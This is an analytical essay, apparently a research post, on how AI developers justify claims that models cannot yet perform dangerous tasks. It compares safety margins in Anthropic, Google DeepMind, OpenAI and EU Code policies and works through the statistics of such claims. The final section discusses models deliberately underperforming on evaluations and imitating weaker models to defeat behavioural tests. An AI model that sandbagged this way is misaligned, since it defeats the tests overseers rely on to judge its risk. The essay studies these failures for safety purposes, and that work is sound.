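| Measure 1.3 | A check that its safety framework suits the models it expects to develop | Next 12 months |
| Measure 7.2 | Details of the safety margin, and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold | None given |
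| Measure 7.3 | An outline of how it will develop the model further and how later models may differ | Next six months |
| Measure 7.6 | An updated report on its most capable models | At least every six months |

Under Measure 7.2, a company states what would invalidate its argument, which outside reviewers found missing from DeepMind's scheming case. If one of the listed conditions occurs, the company has to update its report. A prediction interval would fit most naturally under Measure 1.1. A company that gave an 80% range for the date of each crossing would gradually build a record of its accuracy. But the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to manage the risk, so the EU's AI Office may be the only outsider able to check that record.

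Samwald and colleagues also allow a shortcut for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. If both models score zero, the new one meets this condition even if it is more capable, and could pass as no more dangerous. The company must also know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk, and must leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error. The Code does not define "sufficiently wide" either.

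The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way for companies to show they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list of signatories.

The European Commission began enforcing AI Act rules on August 2, 2026. Its notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says a panel of 60 independent experts supports this work. According to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions. If these are not enough, it can demand access to a model, require safeguards, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or ask a company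 to withdraw the model. Neither notice gives a figure for the safety margin, so the AI Office will have to judge each company's reasoning case by case. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit responsible for these models as small and cites a recommendation that it grow to at least 160 staff by 2030.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to give a warning at a capability level below the dangerous one, with an intended safety buffer of a factor of six in effective compute between the two levels.

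The buffer had to be larger than the step between tests. If a model falls just short of triggering the warning, its successor could have four times as much effective compute by the next test. A sixfold buffer would then leave a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, before the dangerous level. Anthropic wanted this remainder so that training could continue during the tests.

A factor of 1.5 in computing power leaves little time during a large training run. If the run uses computing power at a steady rate and the warning comes on day 60, the model reaches the dangerous level on day 90. The three-monthly tests might not help, because those 30 days could fall between two of them. However, the policy did require Anthropic to pause training after a warning if the necessary security was not ready.

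Anthropic also promised a non-binding internal forecast before each training run, including the likelihood that the model would reach the next danger level. In the policy, the company suggested that more dangerous levels might justify testing at every doubling of effective compute, or a larger buffer.

The buffer lasted until October 2024. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it did not explicitly design its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Staff couldn't predict the buffer confidently with the company's techniques, so they relied on observation and rough estimates. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

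The replacement policy kept the fourfold step but extended the three-month interval to six months because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It replaced the fixed buffer with a requirement to estimate informally how a model would do on the same tasks when the next round of testing began. In a footnote to the May 2025 version, Anthropic said it hoped to make these forecasts reliable enough for judgements about risk, which implies that they were not yet reliable enough. If a model was just below a threshold, the responsible officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

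Anthropic's current policy, from July 2026, has neither the fourfold step nor a numerical buffer and relies instead on regular risk reports. A report can describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days earlier, and the next may not follow for six months, so the information can be seven months old before it is updated. At the 3.6-month doubling time discussed earlier, the time horizon would grow nearly fourfold in seven months. The separate analysis for a significantly more capable public model shortens the gap if staff recognise the improvement.

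The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and promises to delay development only in certain competitive situations. A personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, predicted that some readers would be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". Even a well-measured safety margin protects less if the company may continue development after using it up.

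### A forecast that ended an inability claim

One of Anthropic's current thresholds concerns the automation of AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress accelerates dramatically. In the July 2026 policy, Anthropic applies two tests for this:

1. The company observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI.
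2. Automation of research could plausibly account for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The policy uses effective compute to illustrate a doubled rate of progress. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean two years' growth in one year, or 81-fold. Doubling each researcher's output would not count unless the rate of progress also doubled.

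On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Observation alone might not have shown whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold of 2. That value lies well inside the 95% interval of METR's estimate of the company's acceleration, published five days earlier. METR's comparison period also differs from the policy's baseline, so even an exact figure from METR would not have settled the question.

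The policy doesn't specify how confident Anthropic must be before it "expects" a doubling, so outsiders can't tell how cautious the rule is. If the word means more likely than not, the company could see a 40% chance of crossing the threshold and still treat itself as below it. If the rule tolerated only a 1% chance, the company could no longer do so with the same forecast.

Under the policy, a model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable". If a risk report covers such a model and its public version omits important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the full report, except for legally required redactions, and publish comments on it.

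### Google and OpenAI

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It called for warning tests that would leave an "adequate" safety buffer but did not specify the buffer's size. Since effective compute could grow sixfold between tests, the buffer would have had to be larger than a factor of six to serve the purpose Anthropic intended for its own buffer.

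Google's later alert thresholds work in a similar way. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. The company thought a revised version might reach the critical level within a few months, and it sped up its work on safeguards. The alert came early enough to be useful, but its reliability depended on Google's estimate of how much a few months of work could improve the model.

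OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. This was the smallest increase to require new tests in the three companies' early policies, but OpenAI set no numerical distance between a warning and the dangerous level. The April 2025 version has two main levels, High and Critical. One way to reach Critical in AI self-improvement is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. This threshold is precise, but it doesn't determine how far below it a model must be for OpenAI to judge it safe.

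The rules differ in both the step between tests and the margin:

| Rule | When to test or report again | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold in effective compute |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Fourfold increase, or six months of better elicitation | "Sufficiently" far below the threshold, with an informal forecast |
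| Anthropic, July 2026 | Report every three to six months | No number |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | "Adequate", no number |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than a twofold increase | No number |
| EU Code, 2025 | Report every six months for the most capable models | "Appropriate", no number |

All three companies have signed the EU Code, so they must give the AI Office details of their margins even where their own policies don't state them.

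### How well the companies justify their limits

In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends choosing a threshold in three steps. A company first states its risk tolerance, as a probability and severity of harm. It then uses a risk model to work out which test results and safeguards would keep the risk below that level. Finally, it adds a safety margin, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

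All twelve companies in the assessment scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company without a defined tolerance can't show that its buffer is large enough, because it hasn't decided how often the buffer may fail. The same assessment criticised Google for not describing its buffer, but the lack of a defined tolerance is a more basic problem.

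Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. When the researchers combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion, the total was 54%. The combined score for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes tolerances and thresholds, was 39%, the lowest of the four parts. Companies could therefore improve by adopting one another's best practices, but they would still lack much of what a numerical margin needs.

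The scores measure companies' written commitments, not what they do. A company with a vague framework could still test its models carefully. The assessment also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

### Where developers still claim inability

In February 2026, Anthropic still claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. But Anthropic repeated a warning from the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. The assessments were also more subjective than Anthropic would have liked. It therefore published a separate report on the model's sabotage risk instead of relying on the inability claim alone.

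Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could rule out dangerous levels of AI research ability by showing that a model couldn't yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. These tasks were easier than the dangerous research, which provided a safety margin. That margin had probably stopped working by the time of Opus 4.6. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, so Anthropic could no longer plausibly rely on it failing the shorter tasks. Staff then had to judge directly whether the model could do the dangerous research.

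In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but its policy required it to act as though a model had crossed the capability threshold when it could not rule that out. It still promises safeguards at least this strong for models that can provide such help.

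OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, without definitive evidence that either model met the definition. It still judged GPT-5.3-Codex to be below High in AI self-improvement.

These decisions have their own margin, because the companies added safeguards when they could no longer rule a capability out, before anyone had demonstrated it. The margin's size depends on how much doubt a company accepts before it stops claiming that a model lacks the capability. No company stated a probability with its decision.

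Anthropic expects that when sabotage by AI systems first becomes a plausible risk, a safety case could be fairly simple and rely heavily on what the models can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the case would also need monitoring, restrictions on the models, or evidence that they don't tend to deceive people.

### Numerical or qualitative margins

Anthropic's experience supports the case for qualitative margins. The company found that specific testing methods soon became outdated, and it concluded in 2024 that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise buffer. A numerical margin can look more reliable than the tests behind it. Fixed tests can miss a new danger or give a warning far too early, while a broader argument can include new evidence. The UK safety case template favors a qualitative threshold for similar reasons.

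But Anthropic acknowledges that qualitative rules are harder to enforce, because one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. SaferAI's researchers add that an explicit tolerance makes it visible when a company weakens its standards. The sixfold buffer made Anthropic's practice easier to check, even though the company couldn't meet it reliably. Because the policy contained a number, Anthropic had to report that some of its tests were not designed to establish it, a fault nobody could have found if the policy had only promised to keep models "sufficiently" far from a threshold.

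Effective compute is a convenient unit for a margin during training, but a factor of six doesn't translate directly into a success rate on a dangerous task. The think tank IAPS suggested using yearly probabilities of harm instead. Its *Responsible Scaling* tentatively proposes setting the threshold for one danger level a hundred times lower than the threshold for the next. If the higher threshold were a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year before safeguards, the lower one would be 1 in a million. Decision-makers care about the probability of harm, but someone would still have to infer such small probabilities from test results, because current tests can't measure them directly.

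A company could publish an estimate of its margin with an interval, and later report whether the forecast held. It would not have to treat the estimate as a guarantee. The EU Code already accepts probability distributions for when a model will next cross a threshold, so this would not require new rules. In its 2024 review, Anthropic expected that quantitative predictions might become necessary, but considered the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Its progress has since sped up, but it has not restored a numerical buffer.

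## Whether current methods can meet a stated tolerance

Suppose a developer accepts at most a 5% chance that an inability claim will fail before the next assessment. To check whether the claim meets that tolerance, the developer has to combine the capability of the best model at the end of the interval, the success rate that goes with it, and the number of attempts people will make. If one success is enough to break the claim, then

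chance of failure = average over c of [1 − (1 − p(c))^N]

Here c is capability at the end of the interval, p(c) is the per-attempt success rate at that capability, and N is the number of attempts. The average weights each value of c by its probability.

Unlikely values of the model's success rate can contribute most of the risk. If there is a 90% chance that the success rate per attempt is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 6.4%. A developer who used only the more likely rate would report 0.1%.

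Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a similar calculation for cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Experts give a range for each quantity, and a simulation repeatedly draws values from those ranges to produce a distribution of total damage.

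### A worked illustration

The numbers here are illustrative and do not describe any particular model. They are based on METR's logistic curve relating success to task length, with a slope of 0.8.

1. For the model to succeed in only 1% of attempts, the task's length divided by the model's time horizon must be 99^(1/0.8), or 312. That is 8.3 doublings.
2. Expected growth before the next assessment adds 1.5 doublings, which is about five and a half months of progress at the recent pace.
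3. The standard deviation is 1.0 doublings for the measured horizon, close to what METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies, and 0.5 for growth. Together they give √(1.0² + 0.5²), or 1.12. A one-sided 95% allowance is 1.645 times that, or 1.8 doublings.

The total is about 11.6 doublings, so the dangerous task must be more than 3,000 times as long as the model's horizon today. If the task would take a person 160 hours, the model's horizon can be at most about three minutes. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, the shortest task the developer could rule out would take a person about 60 years.

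This still does not meet the 5% tolerance, because a model with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. With a margin of 11.6 doublings, that chance is about one in three when averaged over the uncertainty in capability.

To keep the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at 5%, p must be about 0.0005. The first step then takes 13.7 doublings instead of 8.3, and the total is about 17. A prediction that a model will fail the 160-hour task would meet this tolerance only if the model's horizon were at most about four seconds. Each further tenfold increase in attempts adds 4.2 doublings.

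A margin of seventeen doublings is stricter than the original tolerance, because it makes the developer 95% confident that the chance of a success is at most 5%. The average chance at that margin is about 2.2%. A margin of 15.5 doublings gives an average of 5%, but raises the permitted horizon only to about 12 seconds. The growth figure also favors the developer, because it leaves out better elicitation and delays in detection.

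### Why nobody has tested this part of the curve

The answer depends heavily on the slope:

| Slope | Margin for 1% per attempt, in doublings | Highest horizon today for a 160-hour task | Margin for 5% in 100 attempts, in doublings | Highest horizon today for a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 14.4 | 27 seconds | 21.6 | 0.2 seconds |
| 0.8 | 11.6 | 3 minutes | 17.0 | 4 seconds |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 10 minutes | 14.3 | 29 seconds |
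| 1.2 | 8.9 | 21 minutes | 12.4 | 1.7 minutes |

METR handled Opus 4.6's failures on very short tasks in two ways, which imply slopes of about 0.6 and 1.0. Switching between them changes the margin for 100 attempts by more than seven doublings, which is more than twice the 3.3 doublings allowed for growth and uncertainty combined.

More data of the usual kind would not show whether current methods can meet a stated tolerance. The longest task in METR's old suite took about 30 hours, so testers would need a model with a horizon of about eight seconds to observe performance 13.7 doublings beyond that horizon. They would also have to run the longest tasks thousands of times to see a few successes.

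The logistic shape is also an assumption. A curve based on the normal distribution can match the logistic one to within a percentage point for success rates between 10% and 90%, where most of the useful data is. But it falls to a success rate of 0.05% after 9.8 doublings of task length instead of 13.7, a 15-fold difference in length.

The calculation also treats the 100 attempts as independent. If the success rate is 1 in 2,000 at some task length, the model may have a small chance at every task, or it may always succeed at one task in 2,000 and never at the rest. In the second case, repeating the same task adds no risk, and the total margin falls from 17 doublings to about 8.7. Repeated runs of METR's tasks usually had the same result, so the actual pattern is probably between these two cases. But users' attempts should vary more than a tester's repeated runs, because users try different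 methods.

### What each remedy changes

Developers have several ways to strengthen a claim, and they affect different parts of the calculation. This table uses the 17-doubling case:

| Remedy | What it reduces | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the horizon twice as precisely | Measurement uncertainty | 0.7 doublings less margin |
| Halve the assessment interval | Expected growth and its uncertainty | 0.9 doublings less margin |
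| Make many attempts at the full-length proxy | Reliance on the curve | About 21,000 straight failures replace the margin |
| Use a proxy six doublings easier | Attempts needed for the same bound | About 760 failures instead of 21,000 |
| Improve elicitation | The gap between measured and real ability | No less margin, but a truer starting point |
| Act on the first partial success | Time during which a failing claim stays in force | Earlier warning |

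More precise measurement and shorter intervals help only a little, because most of the 17 doublings come from the curve. Shorter intervals do, however, also protect against faster progress.

Testing the model on the full-length proxy shortens the extrapolation from 17 doublings to 2.3, made up of 1.5 doublings of expected growth and 0.8 for uncertainty. By the zero-count bound, it takes about 5,800 straight failures to show with 95% confidence that p is no higher than 0.0005. But at a slope of 0.8, growth of 2.3 doublings multiplies the odds of success by about 3.6. The current rate must therefore be lower by the same factor, which raises the requirement to about 21,000 failures. Few developers could run that many attempts at a task that takes a person a month, and the bound and the growth allowance would each still leave a 5% chance of error.

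An easier proxy task makes the test practical. If a 2.5-hour task is a necessary part of the 160-hour one, a model should succeed at it far more often, so each failure is stronger evidence that the model would fail the longer task. At a slope of 0.8, the odds of success differ by a factor of about 28. The proxy works only while models fail it, and leading models now succeed at many tasks of that length. The developer also needs to know that the dangerous task requires the easier one.

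Stronger elicitation can provide more evidence than extra attempts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, one failed campaign with a sensitive test provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean results from a fixed set of prompts.

Developers also have a strong reason to act on a first success when successes are rare. Kaur compares an unacceptable rate of 1 in 10,000 with an acceptable rate of 1 in 20,000. In that comparison, one success in 520 attempts provides about 26 times as much evidence as 520 failures, so a developer who dismisses it as a fluke discards the most informative result in the record.

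A partial success gives useful warning only if the partial task is much easier than the full one. Suppose p on the full 160-hour task has reached 0.0005, and testers also make 100 attempts at a task five doublings shorter, which takes 5 hours. At a slope of 0.8, they have a 56% chance of seeing at least one success on the shorter task. If it is eight doublings shorter, about 38 minutes, the chance is 99%. A developer could therefore drop the claim after the first success on the 38-minute task, but that success would usually come long before any model was dangerous.

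### An older version of the problem

Engineers faced this problem decades ago when they wanted to show that software in aircraft and nuclear plants would almost never fail. The same arithmetic applies to an inability claim, though the event to rule out is a success.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If an assessor starts with no useful knowledge and sees no failures in t₀ hours of testing, the chance of a further t hours without failure is

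t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. To expect a billion hours without a failure with 50% confidence, the assessor needs a billion hours of failure-free testing. Strong prior evidence could shorten the test, but nearly all the confidence would then have to come from that evidence. In one example, an assessor who tests for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours must essentially have believed that figure before the test.

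They also applied the uniform prior to an organisation's record of success with a development method. By the same reasoning, if a developer's last ten inability claims all held, the next has a 1 in 12 chance of being wrong. This estimate is optimistic for AI because it relies on the next case resembling the earlier ones.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long such tests would take. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

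They also examined whether extrapolation could replace testing. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. A straight line through the logarithms of the rates predicted that the program would be reliable enough after 23 bugs had been removed. Finding the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years on average, even if the rates had kept following the line. A developer can extend a capability curve into its tail much faster than that, but the resulting prediction is just as hard to check.

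Inability claims can be much less demanding than aircraft requirements. If the tolerance is a 5% chance of any success in 100 attempts, supporting the claim takes thousands of straight failures rather than billions. But a widely available model might face a million attempts, and a decision-maker might accept only a 0.1% chance of any success. The success rate per attempt must then be at most one in a billion, and a direct test would need about three billion straight failures.

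Looking back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini said that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence available. They rejected the common reading that their first paper had set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made much larger tests possible, so other doubts had become more important, such as whether the equipment that ran and scored the tests was correct. AI developers are in a similar position when a model can easily make thousands of attempts at a proxy task, but the proxy may be the wrong one.

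### Replies from conservative Bayesian methods

An assessor can respond to the 1993 papers by making a smaller claim than that a system is safe for a billion hours. The assessor can show that the system will probably be safe for the next year, then use that year to gather evidence for a longer claim. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work this out for self-driving vehicles in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*.

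The method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend, then calculates the result under the least favourable complete prior that fits those beliefs. In the simplest case, the only input is the probability that the system has no dangerous faults, and therefore a failure rate of zero.

For an inability claim, that input becomes the prior probability that the model cannot do the task under any of the conditions covered. If the model has failed 100 times, Bishop and colleagues' results imply the following requirements for 95% confidence that it will keep failing:

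| Further attempts | Prior probability of complete inability needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 50% |
| 50 | 72% |
| 100 | 82% |
| 500 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 95% |

The method works well for short forecasts. With even odds at the start, 100 failures support a claim about the next 20 attempts. For a claim about 10,000 further attempts, the developer must be almost 95% confident before the test, so the failures add almost nothing.

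The estimate depends heavily on the prior. A forecaster who put 50% on complete inability and spread the rest evenly over all success rates would give a 0.5% chance of a success in the next 100 attempts. The chance rises to 17% under the worst prior with the same 50% on complete inability, which puts the other 50% on a success rate of about 1 in 114. A model with that rate would fairly often fail every attempt in the test, but could well succeed in the next 100. A developer who can't explain why such a rate is implausible has no good reason to report 0.5%.

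Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, find a similar increase in required testing when the assessor specifies slightly more about the prior. To be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 demands without a failure. An assessor who specifies only how much probability lies in each of three ranges, using the same amounts as the uniform prior, needs between about 39,000 and 47,000 in the worst case. They acknowledge that these partial beliefs strongly influence the result when the reliability is very high.

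Dependence between tests can make a stated tolerance harder to meet. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), under some prior beliefs about correlation, a long run without failures eventually lowers a cautious assessor's confidence in the software. Someone testing an AI model might reason similarly if its unbroken record of failures began to look more like a fixed policy than a series of real attempts.

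The forecasts also cover an amount of use, not a length of time. Bishop and colleagues show that if vehicles join a fleet at a constant rate, evidence that covers five times the fleet's past operation lasts only 1.45 times as long as the past period. A developer with a growing number of users would face the same effect, so a claim expected at launch to hold for six months could expire sooner.

The treatment of new versions is the hardest part to carry over to AI. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, show how an old system's good record can support claims about its replacement if there is evidence that the replacement is no worse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that extends this to vehicles whose software changes, again under assumptions of improvement.

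For an inability claim, the usual assumption that a successor is "no worse" than its predecessor means that it is no more capable. This assumption fails because developers build successors to be more capable. It might hold for a smaller, cheaper model that does worse than its predecessor on every related test. For the next frontier model, the developer needs a limit on how much more capable it could be, and setting that limit again requires the uncertain growth forecast.

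Regulators handle the limits of testing differently. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation regulators do not require a statistical demonstration for software faults and instead check that the manufacturer followed good practice. Britain's nuclear regulator requires one argument based on production quality and another based on independent checks, including statistical testing. But the nuclear approach usually applies to systems that have less extreme requirements and are one of several layers of protection. An inability claim would be easier to support as one of several safeguards than as the only reason to release a model.

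### Whether tests can set an upper bound at all

The calculations so far assume that testers can measure what a model is able to do. But Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success proves a model has at least that much ability, while failures cannot establish an upper limit. Redwood Research argues that elicitation can bound the risk under certain conditions.

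Barnett and Thiergart are partly discussing a different limit from Redwood Research. They mean everything a model could do with any future prompt, tool or training, while Redwood Research means what a particular group of people, or the model itself, could do in a fixed deployment. In Redwood Research's method, testers replace those people with a team at least as capable, and the untrusted model with a version trained to cause as much harm as it can. An inability claim with a stated period and threat needs only this narrower limit.

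**Elicitation.** Barnett and Thiergart's main premise is that testers have no principled way to know whether they have found a model's best performance. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of a set of software weaknesses in its first published test. With better scaffolding, it exploited 71% with a single attempt and all of them with several. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, a rise from 5% to 71% equals almost seven doublings, twice the allowance for growth and uncertainty in the worked illustration.

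The premise is true, but testers do not need to get the best possible performance from a model to rule out misuse by a weaker group, such as the lone terrorists in Redwood Research's example. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle outperform such a group, though in 2024 they thought existing tests were far from good enough. They doubt that testers could match a state's specialists, whose abilities are secret.

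Testers keep that advantage only while the developer controls the weights and can withdraw access when a newly published method works. Barnett and Thiergart's objection is much stronger when the weights are public or stolen.

**Learning during use.** Barnett and Thiergart also point out that a model might learn missing skills from information in its prompt. A test in which it fails every component of a task would then understate what it could do with a good textbook. Testers can partly address this by supplying the documents, examples and time that a real user would have, but they can't easily test learning that takes weeks. Redwood Research is also concerned that a model could learn over a month in ways that developers cannot reproduce with ordinary training.

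Barnett and Thiergart's premise that a dangerous ability may arrive without warning signs holds up well, and the experiments in which training runs split into two groups make it more plausible. When the risk is misuse, a developer can still catch a sudden jump in ability by fully testing each new model before release. That makes the interval for successors almost zero, so one assessment no longer covers several models. Testing before release doesn't help if the model could cause harm inside the company during training or testing.

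Behavioural tests are weakest when the model might be deliberately underperforming. Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that no behavioural test can detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one, so a safety case based on behaviour alone must assume that the model is performing as well as it can.

Redwood Research accepts that prompting may not be enough and relies on training. If a model underperforms in training the same way it does in the test, and training penalises this, the habit should disappear. Ordinary training is likely to remove the behaviour if the model underperforms on many tasks. If it underperforms on only a few, it may escape this but leave a suspicious gap in its abilities. However, testers can easily notice that gap only when they know what score to expect, and a zero looks normal on a new dangerous task where every earlier model also scored zero.

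Researchers can test this defence by building models that hide an ability and checking whether training recovers it. If training recovered abilities hidden by several methods, that would be evidence that the elicitation works. Redwood Research notes that such models underperform because someone designed them to, and a model that learned to underperform by itself might resist training differently. The test also can't cover abilities that developers don't know how to bring out.

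Training also needs a good standard of performance. Barnett and Thiergart point out that people can't provide examples of attacks that nobody has discovered. Reinforcement learning can reward results without examples, but a model may never try the strategy that would work, either by chance or because it avoids that strategy. Redwood Research suggests that people or other models propose strategies and check that the model makes a serious effort. This helps only with strategies that the overseers can think of and judge.

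These conditions are easiest to meet when a developer controls access to a model, tests every release, and claims that amateurs cannot use the model for a known kind of attack. They are hardest to meet for a claim that a highly capable model could not cause harm on its own. In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year", according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. By July of that year, Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped making this argument about biology for some of their new models.
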